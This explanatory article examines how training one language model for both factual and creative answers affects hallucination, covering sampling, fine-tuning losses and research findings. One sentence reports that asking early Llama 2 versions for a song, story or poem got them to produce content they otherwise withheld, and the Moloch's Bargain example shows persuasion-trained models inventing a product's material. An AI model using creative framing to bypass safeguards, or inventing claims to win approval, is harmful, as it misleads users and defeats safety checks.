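# Training one language model for both creative and factual answers: how the two aims conflict and how they can be separated

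## What factual and creative prompts ask of the same model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on instructions and answers. Some people want facts from the assistant and others want something made up. The same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) produce both kinds of answer, so training aimed at one kind can change the other.

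*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making fine-tuned models more accurate, uses two prompts to show why prompts need sorting. Both come from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chat models. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" calls for accurate facts and a concise summary, while for "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon", imagination matters more than strict factuality.

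Both prompts constrain some parts of the answer and leave others free. A history of coffee can begin with a trade route or a breakfast table and be worded in thousands of ways, as long as the dates and places are correct. The story needs a pig and a moon, and a pig named Rosa in the first paragraph should still be Rosa in the last. Another Open Assistant user asked for a three-minute dinner-table story for three developers eating pizza, with the words "zombie" and "ethernet" in it. Only the wording of the coffee history can vary freely, whereas most of the pig story's content can vary too.

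### Sampling and temperature

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt *x* and the tokens so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws the next token at random according to them. This drawing is sampling. The developer can sharpen or flatten the probabilities first with a setting called temperature, *T*:

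pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and the rest less likely, and near 0 the program almost always picks the top token. Above 1, the probabilities move closer together, so unlikely tokens are picked more often. The table shows this for one line from each answer, with invented starting probabilities and, for simplicity, only four possible words.

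| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"The earliest firm evidence of coffee drinking comes from fifteenth-century …"** | | | |
| Yemen (correct) | 98.8% | 85% | 58% |
| Ethiopia | 0.9% | 8% | 18% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 4% | 13% |
| India | 0.1% | 3% | 11% |
| **"The pig built her rocket out of …"** | | | |
| tin | 56% | 40% | 32% |
| straw | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| cheese | 14% | 20% | 23% |
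| umbrellas | 8% | 15% | 20% |

On the coffee line, the chance of naming a wrong country is about 1% at T = 0.5, 15% at T = 1 and 42% at T = 2. If an answer contains twenty independent choices like this one, the chance of getting all twenty right is about 78% at T = 0.5 and only 4% at T = 1. On the pig line, no word is wrong, but a low temperature reduces variety. Two stories sampled at T = 0.5 use the same rocket material 39% of the time, compared with 26% at T = 2.

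A developer could use a low sampling temperature for factual prompts and a high one for creative prompts, if the system could tell them apart. But temperature only reshapes the probabilities the model learned in training, so most of the problem lies in training. If a model gives 60% to a wrong birthplace and 40% to the right one, lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.5 raises the wrong one to 69%. If it gives 95% to "tin" and 5% to "straw" in a creative answer, raising T from 1 to 2 still leaves "tin" at 81%.

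### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, but it is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, called post-training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and then stopped.

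In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the weights so that the model gives each token *y* of the example a higher probability. Training minimises this loss:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the example's next word a probability of 85%, that word adds 0.16 to the loss; at 8%, it adds 2.53. The loss is summed over the answer's tokens and has no term for truth, so it is calculated the same way for "Yemen" in a history as for "cheese" in a story. Lambert describes this stage as teaching formatting and the basis of instruction-following.

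Preference training works on whole answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training then raises the probability of the preferred answer y₊ relative to the rejected answer y₋, measuring both against a frozen copy π₀ of the model as it stood before this stage:

L = − log σ( β · [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

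Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. SFT gives the model only answers to imitate, while a preference pair also includes one to avoid. Lambert sees this stage as largely about style and preferences that people find hard to quantify, and reports that what the model learns from it carries over between domains far better than what it learns from SFT.

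In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers instead of learning from fixed examples. A reward model scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is a scalar, a single number r(x, y) that must reflect accuracy, liveliness, length and tone all at once. A lively history of coffee with two invented dates and a duller one with no invented dates can both score 7 out of 10, in which case training does not favour the true one. Lin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that one scalar cannot easily cover several skills and probably gives factuality too little weight. More generally, Lambert argues that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so a model can over-optimise it. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

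A newer variant, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Parts of a coffee history could be checked this way, but hardly anything in the pig story could be, beyond whether it includes a pig and a moon.

### Why everything goes into one mix

Developers usually put stories, biographies, code and small talk into a single instruction-tuning mix, although they could in principle train separately for facts and fiction. A baseline from Lin and colleagues is a typical small-scale example. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a pretrained Meta model, on 3,200 Open Assistant instructions, each with the best human answer. They then ran DPO on preference pairs, for which they added 20,000 generated instructions and used the fine-tuned model itself to score candidate answers. They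 used the same two steps and the same score for fact-based and creative prompts.

The reasons for training one model on both kinds of prompt are mostly practical. A chat product has one text box, and nobody knows in advance which kind a user will type. Much of what SFT teaches applies to both, such as answering the request instead of continuing it, keeping to the format, and stopping when done. Two models cost more to train and host than one, and they require a way to choose between them. Many requests are also both creative and factual, such as one for the history of coffee as told by a pig on the moon, with the correct dates.

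### Measuring accuracy and variety

Factuality is how well an answer agrees with the world. FActScore is a common automatic measure of it for long answers. A program splits the answer into single claims, checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that the reference supports. Lin and colleagues applied it to biographies of 183 people. The pretrained Llama-2 7B scored 39.1, with about 14 correct facts and 22 wrong ones per biography. When given retrieved documents, the same model scored 55.4. This is a small model from 2023, so the figures illustrate the measure, not present-day error rates. The counts matter as much as the percentage, because an answer can score 100 by making only one safe claim.

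Faithfulness is agreement with a source in the prompt, so it differs from factuality when the source is wrong. For example, London's first coffee house opened in 1652. If a user pastes in an article that misprints the year as 1752, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful. The common measure of faithfulness is a source-checked hallucination rate, which is the share of summaries with at least one claim that the document does not support. A person or a judging model compares each summary with its document to find these claims.

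For output diversity, researchers sample the same prompt several times and measure how alike the answers are. One usual way is to convert each answer into a vector *e*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and to average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

diversity = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Ten samples give 45 pairs to compare. The resulting diversity score doesn't measure quality, since ten pages of unrelated gibberish would score high. A low score isn't always bad either, because ten histories of coffee should resemble one another much more than ten stories about a pig.

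### Two opposite errors

A model can fail by inventing facts when the user wants accuracy. Asked for the history of coffee, it may describe a sultan who never reigned and a decree that nobody issued, in the same confident tone as the true parts. It can also fail by repeating a stock answer when the user wants variety. Ten requests for the pig story may produce ten pigs called Penelope, each with a rocket in the barn. Post-training tends to push models towards this second failure. A model can fail in both ways at once, for instance by giving the same false origin of coffee every time, so the two are not ends of a single scale. The obvious remedies still conflict. Concentrating probability on fewer answers improves the history if those answers are true, but it makes the stories more alike.

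Made-up content becomes an error when it is presented as fact. The best-known tale of coffee's origin is a legend about an Ethiopian goatherd named Kaldi, whose goats grew lively after eating the berries. A history of coffee that presents this legend as fact contains a hallucination. A history can include it without error by labeling it as legend, and a bedtime story can tell it without a label.

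*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both parties know are not the speaker's own views. Performative assertions include brainstorming, persuasive essays, role-play and even lies that the user has asked for. The model can also explain what a tarot card means within the practice of tarot without vouching for tarot, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can still ask whether the cards predict anything.

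When Claude makes a sincere claim, Anthropic wants it to tell no white lies and to express no more or less confidence than it has. This standard can also apply during a performance. A company may give Claude a persona with another name, but the persona may not claim to be human when a user sincerely asks whether it is.

This test depends on shared understanding, not genre, which makes it harder to apply than it seems. A user who asks for the history of coffee in a pirate's voice knows that the voice is a performance but probably takes the dates as real. The answer then contains both performed and sincere assertions, sometimes in the same sentence.

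OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks its rules from strongest to weakest as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The early-2025 version put the rules against lying and factual errors at User level and "Be creative" at Guideline level, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, places the standards for factual accuracy and creativity in the same section. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates a few fixed rules from defaults that users can override, and gives the example of a user who asks for a roasting. By the same logic, a request for a story would suspend the default against false statements during the story, though this is an inference from the ranking.

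When the user wants facts, OpenAI (2025) lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. The newest revision, of 18 August 2026, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Factual and creative prompts call for different handling of a false premise. A good answer to "Why did Brazil ban coffee in 1850?" points out that the ban never happened, while a good answer to "Why did the pig leave the moon?" goes along with the invented event.

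Both companies are describing intentions. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document, and the training formulas above allow for that because none of them has a term for sincerity. The model can learn whether a false sentence counts as a story or a mistake only from the example answers developers choose and the way they score its samples.

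## How a model settles whether to report or invent, and which prompts it gets wrong

A chat model chooses a generation strategy for each answer. It reports what it learned in training or finds in the prompt, invents freely, or declines to answer. It learns which strategy to use during training, and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is simple enough to derive mathematically when mixing stories and facts causes trouble.

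### When a shared mix causes harm

Let q(x) be the share of training examples that have the prompt *x*. The average SFT loss over the whole mix is then

L = Σₓ q(x) · [average of −log p(y|x) over the example answers to x]

Each term contains the model's probabilities for a single prompt, so a perfectly flexible model could minimise each term separately, with accurate histories for the coffee prompt and made-up adventures for the pig prompt. Adding a million pig stories to the training data would not change its best answer about coffee. Training such a model on both kinds of answer makes neither kind worse, provided the prompt shows which kind the user wants.

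Some prompts don't reveal it. Suppose 1,000 training examples all have the prompt "Write a short biography of the marine biologist Elena Marsh". In 800 of them the user was a game designer who needed a character, and the example answer is fiction. In the other 200 the user meant a real Elena Marsh, and the answer is accurate. The model sees the same words each time, so it can have only one probability *p* of inventing. If *a* is the share of inventing examples, the choice of strategy adds this to the loss:

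−a · log p − (1 − a) · log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, −a/p + (1 − a)/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = a. The same reasoning applied to whole answers gives the SFT optimum:

p(y|x) = a · p_invent(y|x) + (1 − a) · p_report(y|x)

With 800 inventing and 200 reporting examples, a = 0.8, so the best possible model invents 80% of the time. More training or a bigger network won't change that. If a developer counts each factual example four times, a = 800 / (800 + 4 × 200) = 0.5, and the model invents half the time. Reducing invention to 5% would require counting each factual example 76 times, and the game designers would then get a factual biography 95% of the time.

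Weighting changes which users get the wrong kind of answer. If later users have the same 80:20 ratio, the unweighted model gives 32% of them the wrong kind, and the fourfold weighting raises that to 50%. The weighting may still be the better choice, because a false biography of a real person does more harm than a dull game character.

Under the formula, the model invents 80% of the biographies and keeps the other 20% accurate, rather than making each one 80% false. The odds of invention are therefore 4 to 1 before the first word, and the opening words change them. Suppose an opening like "The sea was the first thing Elena loved" is ten times as common in the invented biographies as in the accurate ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 40 to 1, and the optimal model invents the rest 98% of the time. After a dry opening that is ten times as common in the accurate biographies, the odds are 4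 to 10, and the model still invents 29% of the time. So a user who only wanted a livelier first sentence may get invented dates later in the biography.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. If a single word determines whether the model reports or invents, and inventing has 80% of the probability, T = 0.5 raises that to 94%.

Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the answer with the higher reward, so it doesn't settle on the average either. If the reward model gives a vivid invented biography an 8 and an accurate one a 6, training keeps making invention more likely for everyone who types that prompt, until the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops it. Adding a phrase such as "for my game" helps because it creates two distinct prompts, and the loss again has a separate part for each.

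Real models fall short of the ideal one even on clear prompts. Most prompts never occurred in training, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and *a* in effect depends on what the new prompt resembles. For example, a request for a vivid account of Marie Curie's first winter in Paris resembles prompts with factual answers because it names her, but it also resembles prompts with fictional answers because it asks for a "vivid account". A person sees that "vivid" applies to the prose and not to the dates, but a model has to learn this from examples, and a training mix in which nearly every vivid answer is fiction contains little evidence for it.

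The model's capacity is also finite, and all prompts share the same weights, so an update that makes an invented date more likely after "In the spring of" in a story can also change what follows those words in a history. This is task interference, in which training on one kind of task worsens performance on another. The derivation does not give the size of this loss, which only experiments can measure. Factual examples in the training mix can also teach the model to invent on their own, if their answers contain facts unfamiliar to it.

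### Does one model have to be worse at both?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that a "do-everything" model must end up worse at both jobs. They start from the temperature trade-off described earlier, in which the less likely words that make a text novel also bring in fabrications, so no fixed temperature suits both.

They recognise that a spread of probability can have two causes. The model may lack the fact, or the context may allow many good continuations, as in a story. Only in the first case is exploring dangerous. But they hold that models have no explicit mechanism for telling the two apart, so the sampler can't adapt. They then write accuracy *A* and creativity *C* as shares of a fixed total capacity κ:

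A + α · C = κ, and so dA = −α · dC

Here α is the weight on creativity, and any gain in creativity now reduces accuracy. They also argue that a model must improvise to write anything new, so it has to give some probability to text that its training data doesn't directly support. Such text counts as originality in fiction but as fabrication in an answer to a factual question.

The equation is the weak point. The paper proves other results, such as that every model in a computable list must fail on some question, but it only assumes that the total here is fixed. The trade-off follows from that assumption in one line of algebra. The paper doesn't show that real models have reached this limit, and a model below it can improve on both counts.

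The model in the earlier coffee-and-pig table gave "Yemen" 85% at T = 1 and spread its rocket materials 40, 25, 20 and 15%. Another model could give "Yemen" 99% and each material 25% at the same temperature. It would be more accurate on the coffee prompt and more varied on the pig prompt, because the softmax computes a separate set of probabilities for every context. *A* and *C* are averages over different prompts, so a model that conditions on the prompt can raise one without lowering the other. Mohsin and colleagues themselves let α depend on the task, low for medical diagnosis and high for fiction, and the task is usually clear from the prompt.

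The evidence on temperature is also weaker than their account suggests. They cite *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) for the claim that temperature governs the trade-off. In that study, Peeperkorn and colleagues varied only the temperature, keeping the model and prompt fixed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a mathematical study of temperature, summarises that result as a very weak correlation between temperature and creativity. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025), a benchmark that scores useful and defective hallucinations separately, compared T = 1.0 with T = 0.4. The lower setting gave more precise and less exploratory answers, while the combined score for innovation and factuality barely changed. This is consistent with a trade-off as temperature changes, but it doesn't show whether better training could raise the combined score.

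The claim that a single model must be too cautious for stories and too loose for facts is partly right. On the Elena Marsh prompt, one model must do worse than two specialists whose users pick the right one, because the user's choice supplies the information that the prompt leaves out. With finite capacity, one model may also do somewhat worse on clear prompts. Neither point shows that the claim holds in general.

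### Evidence that models do condition on the prompt

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports an early measurement of how much a chat model's answers to the same prompt overlap in wording. The researchers tested successive versions of their model, from SFT through several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. They gave each version 10 creative prompts, such as "Write a poem", and 10 factual ones, such as asking for a country's capital. They sampled 25 answers per prompt at each of 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and used a score called Self-BLEU to measure the overlap.

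On the creative prompts, raising the temperature still made answers more varied, much as it had before RLHF. On the factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same answer whatever the temperature. The paper describes this as the model rescaling its own temperature to suit the context. Training had sharpened the probabilities on factual prompts and left them flatter on creative ones, which would be unexpected under a fixed trade-off.

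The test is narrow. Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs, not their truth, and all twenty prompts are easy to classify as creative or factual. "Write a poem" clearly calls for invention, and none of the prompts mixed the two aims, as a request for a vivid biography would.

In the same paper, testers who tried to provoke harmful answers reported that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early versions of the model to produce content that those versions otherwise withheld. The testers were commenting on safety, not measuring accuracy, but their report shows how a creative cue can also switch off behaviour that should stay on.

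#### Recognising a name

Other experiments study the choice between answering and declining by looking inside the model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This tool expresses a model's internal activations as a combination of many directions. Only a few directions are active at a time, and some have a meaning people can interpret.

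They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for directions that were active for one group but not the other, and found some that separated the groups across all four types. One responds to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", another to the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The separation was clearest in the middle layers, before the model began its answer.

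The researchers tested whether these directions affect the model's answers by strengthening or removing them. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the weights cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it declined to describe without this change. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

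The autoencoders learned these directions from the base model, before any chat training, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The result also counts against the idea that models cannot separate missing knowledge from harmless variety, because a signal for whether the model can recall facts about a name is at least part of what that separation requires.

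In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of internal features that push the model towards "I can't answer" and are active by default whenever someone addresses the assistant. Features for familiar names suppress this group, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the suppression, so the model apologises. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

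These experiments explain only part of how a model chooses. The interventions had to be far stronger than the activations that occur naturally, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Both sets of experiments also concern reporting and declining, and treat invention as an accident that happens when declining fails. A pig story requires the model to invent on purpose, about a pig that isn't in its memory. Neither team tested how a request for fiction affects these circuits.

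### Rare names and citations

A false answer alone doesn't show that a model chose the wrong strategy, because the model may never have learned the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a confabulation if it persists however the model is prompted, and a semantic illusion if the same model, without further training, answers an equivalent question correctly. The model should have declined to answer in the first case, because it lacks the fact, and reported the fact in the second, where something in the prompt prevented it from doing so.

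Rare names mostly produce missing-fact errors. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*, asked five OpenAI models to explain 200 terms from the rarest 30% of Wikipedia titles, and two people checked each answer. GPT-4, then the strongest, was wrong on 19.5%. Errors were more likely for rarer terms. Those models are now outdated, but the mechanism fits the circuit work. A model has to detect that it lacks the fact, which is hard when the name looks like thousands of others.

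A model asked for a citation can name the wrong paper when it recognizes a researcher's name but doesn't reliably know their work. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, it declined. Some of the model's familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers weakened them further, the model eventually declined to answer. His name was familiar enough for the model to answer, although it had no reliable list of his papers. This is one prompt on one model, so it illustrates how such an error can arise but not how often it does.

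### Museum labels, memoirs and other narrative forms

A request can ask for facts in a literary form. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested such requests with 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. They turned each event into 11 kinds of prompt, including a plain question, a book chapter, a newspaper article, a commemorative speech, a social media post and a museum label. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

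One prompt asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The reference event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals. A model instead wrote a fluent label about a dam that burst on 24 August and killed hundreds, and it named the river. The prompt hadn't named the event, so the model had to recall it, and the label format left no place to say that it was unsure which accident was meant.

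Under neutral prompts, the share of answers that the judges did not place closer to the facts ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B, and it also varied with the format of the prompt. These shares overstate invention, because they include answers that softened an atrocity or treated both versions as equally valid. They also depend heavily on the judge. For GPT-4.1 mini, one judge put the share at 8% and another at 28%. The models were mid-sized, and all had larger successors by the time the paper appeared. The design is still close to ideal for telling whether a model lacks a fact or is misled by the genre, because the event stays the same while the form changes.

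Models are more likely to invent when asked to write autobiography. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked a book about her own life that OpenAI models had drafted in 2025 as 366 first-person daily entries. The models received a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day, but not her records. A different AI system compared the central scene of every entry with her memoirs, talks and other writings.

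| Verdict on the day's scene | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record confirms it | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real people or places, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| No link to the record | 108 | 29.5% |
| The record contradicts it | 19 | 5.2% |

The 97% figure is not a falsehood rate, because a scene can be real without leaving a trace. Only 19 entries contained claims that the records disprove, such as mentions of children she never had. The template also required a touching memory each day, so the models had to either invent one or refuse. They followed the template and placed the invented memories among her real employers and cities, where a reader would take them as true.

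In later tests from the same audit, models current in August 2026 produced no confirmed scenes from the same inputs. When the prompt included excerpts from her records, 83.3% of scenes still failed. Missing facts therefore explain only part of the problem, and supplying them doesn't make a model treat a memoir prompt as a request to report facts. These results call for caution because the audit covers one person's life, its author is also its subject, and AI raters assigned the labels. Independent raters reproduced the overall failure rate, but their estimates of the share of scenes with real settings ranged from 43% to 82%.

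Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, looked for a more general link between storytelling and falsehood. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate a text's narrativity, which they define as the probability that it is a story, and ran it on three existing datasets of dialogue replies labelled for hallucination.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinated replies | Narrativity, hallucinated | Narrativity, other |
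|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies score higher in all three datasets. Sui and colleagues take this as a reason to value confabulation, since people also use stories to make sense of incomplete information. The result is weaker evidence about language models than it appears, because the clearest gaps, about half a standard deviation, come from FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, and BEGIN, where people wrote some of them. In HaluEval, the only set from a chat model, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The study also shows only an association between storytelling and hallucination. A reply such as "My uncle grew up there and loved it" reads like a story and has no support in the source, but nobody has shown that the storytelling caused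 the unsupported claim. One could test this by asking a model for the same facts in a narrative style and a plain style, then counting the errors in each.

Builders of specialised systems treat style and accuracy as separate jobs. *AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing biographies of imperial China's *jinshi*, men who had passed the highest civil service examination, in the style of traditional historical writing. The researchers fine-tuned a model for the style and used other components to handle the facts by retrieving documents and correcting errors during writing. The system's hallucination rate was 47.6% lower than that of the baselines. This figure is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it how many errors the historical style had caused.

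Errors in such texts are hard to count. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) tested several automatic detectors on stories that explain scientific papers to particular audiences. Most detectors come from work on summaries, where anything absent from the source is suspect, but a story has to add things such as a setting, a comparison or a character who asks questions. One simple detector flagged metaphors as invented entities because they were capitalised. A language model acting as judge did better, since it can take account of paraphrase and context. The choice of detector may therefore partly explain a high error rate on narrative prompts, or a low one if the detector only checks names.

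### Sales copy, role-play and suppositions

Marketing copy can praise a real product but shouldn't change what it is made of. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) includes a sales pitch for a case, written by models trained to win over an audience. The original model's pitch made no claim about the material. After one kind of training for audience approval, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another it said the case was silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. The example shows how rewarding persuasion can turn vague praise into an invented specification, but it was selected as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often the error happens.

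Users can also ask outright for slanted text. When Ortu and colleagues told their models to write the revisionist version of each event, between 81% and 97% of answers departed from the factual account. Whether that is a failure depends on the shared understanding discussed earlier. A debating student who asks for the other side's case knows the answer is slanted, but someone who later reads it as a newspaper article doesn't.

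In historical role-play, the appropriate answer can be factually false. Asked in 1882 how parents pass on their traits, Charles Darwin might have described tiny particles called gemmules, which don't exist. A model playing Darwin should give the same answer, because an explanation of DNA would be true but out of character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes both statements that people in a persona's era believed and statements they would have rejected. Its 30 personas include fictional ones such as C-3PO, for whom "The Force binds the galaxy together" counts as true. These statements concern what a character would believe. They don't show how often a model playing Darwin invents a letter or a meeting that a pupil then copies into an essay, and the evidence on that is still anecdotal.

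A model can also make the opposite mistake and report facts when the user asked it to suppose something false. Du and colleagues define hallucination as any output that violates the instruction, so for them a true statement can be an error. They wrote 150 reasoning problems with false premises, for instance that insulators conduct electricity, and asked models to accept each premise and say what followed. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both had relatively high error rates, apparently for different reasons. GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, while Du and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 reverted to the facts because it had learned so well which sentences are likely. In all five models, errors were more common where the false premise was a less likely sentence than the true one, but the link was statistically significant in only three. Their explanation for GPT-4 is a plausible guess, because GPT-4 was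 not among those three and they had to measure likelihood with a different model, RoBERTa, as OpenAI doesn't expose the internals of its own.

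## How fine-tuning on example answers can teach invention

A training mix without fiction can still teach a model to invent facts. Suppose the mix contains an accurate biography of Elena Marsh, a real but obscure person, which says she was born in Whitby. The pretraining data contained nothing about her. After "She was born in", the pretrained model gives 60% of its probability to town names, spread evenly over 100 towns, and 40% to vaguer continuations such as "a coastal village". Whitby gets 0.6%, which adds 5.12 to the loss.

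Training can lower the loss by storing the link between Marsh and Whitby, but this is slow because nothing else in the data uses the link. It can also make the model more likely to name a town. If all the probability moves to town names, Whitby gets 1% and the loss falls to 4.61, although the model has learned nothing about Marsh. Thousands of unfamiliar birthplaces, dates and employers have the same effect, since each one rewards a specific detail over a vague phrase or an admission of ignorance. The model then names a town for anybody, and the town is nearly always wrong when the model knows nothing about the person.

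If the model learned the birthplace in pretraining, it can lower the loss by recalling it, so training strengthens recall instead of guessing. The harm therefore depends on how well the answer matches what that particular model learned. Even an entirely accurate biography can strengthen recall in a large model but teach guessing to a small one that never learned the facts in it.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

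In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this harm on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023. They used factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", whose answers were only a few words long, so that answer length could not affect the result. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using different example prompts and some random sampling. They counted a question as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions.

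The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. By 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown examples did clear damage. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

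accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the training set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training for 50 epochs on known examples alone did little harm, so long training can't be the whole explanation.

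The test questions were about facts outside the training set, so the model was getting worse at recalling what it had learned in pretraining. The largest drop came from training only on unknown examples. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on kinds of fact that never appeared in the training set, so training on "where is it located" questions could hurt answers to "who founded it" questions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a general behaviour of answering without drawing on its knowledge.

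A later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at what changes inside the model. The researchers invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a model about some of these people through further pretraining, which let them control exactly what it knew. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but for one attribute they used only people it had not been taught about. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had been taught about.

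They also measured attention, the weight a model puts on each earlier word when it produces the next one. Training on unknown facts lowered the attention to the person's name, so the model relied more on the rest of the question. For "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", the rest of the question is enough to produce a plausible subject but not the right one. This evidence is correlational, but an intervention supports the explanation. Training on a small number of known facts at the end restored the attention and cut the errors substantially.

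The harm depended on how the unknown facts were distributed as well as how many there were. A few unfamiliar examples of an attribute did more harm on their own than when mixed with known examples of the same attribute. Errors also spread to other tasks mainly through similar wording, not similar meaning. Most of these runs used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model by current standards.

The effect persists in newer small models. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) reduced false claims in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B by limiting the training answers to what the base model had already learned. Their most effective method kept a claim only if the base model could reproduce it consistently. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that training on accurate reference text improved factuality less than training on text the model had generated itself and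 rated as true. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in FLAME's pilot study. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched Llama 3's instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. The largest current models have learned far more than the models in these studies, so fewer answers will be unfamiliar to them, but how much of the effect remains at that size is an open question.

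For developers who do want to add new facts during fine-tuning, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes self-distillation, in which the model also learns from a saved copy of itself. The copy is saved at the end of the first epoch, when a model has learned few of the unknown facts, according to Gekhman and colleagues' evidence.

### Where the wrong answers come from

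A model that lacks the facts still has to produce something. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it falls back on a "blind guess", a single spread of answers that it uses for every question it can't place. Training sets the guess by minimising the loss over the unfamiliar examples:

P_guess = the P that minimises Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

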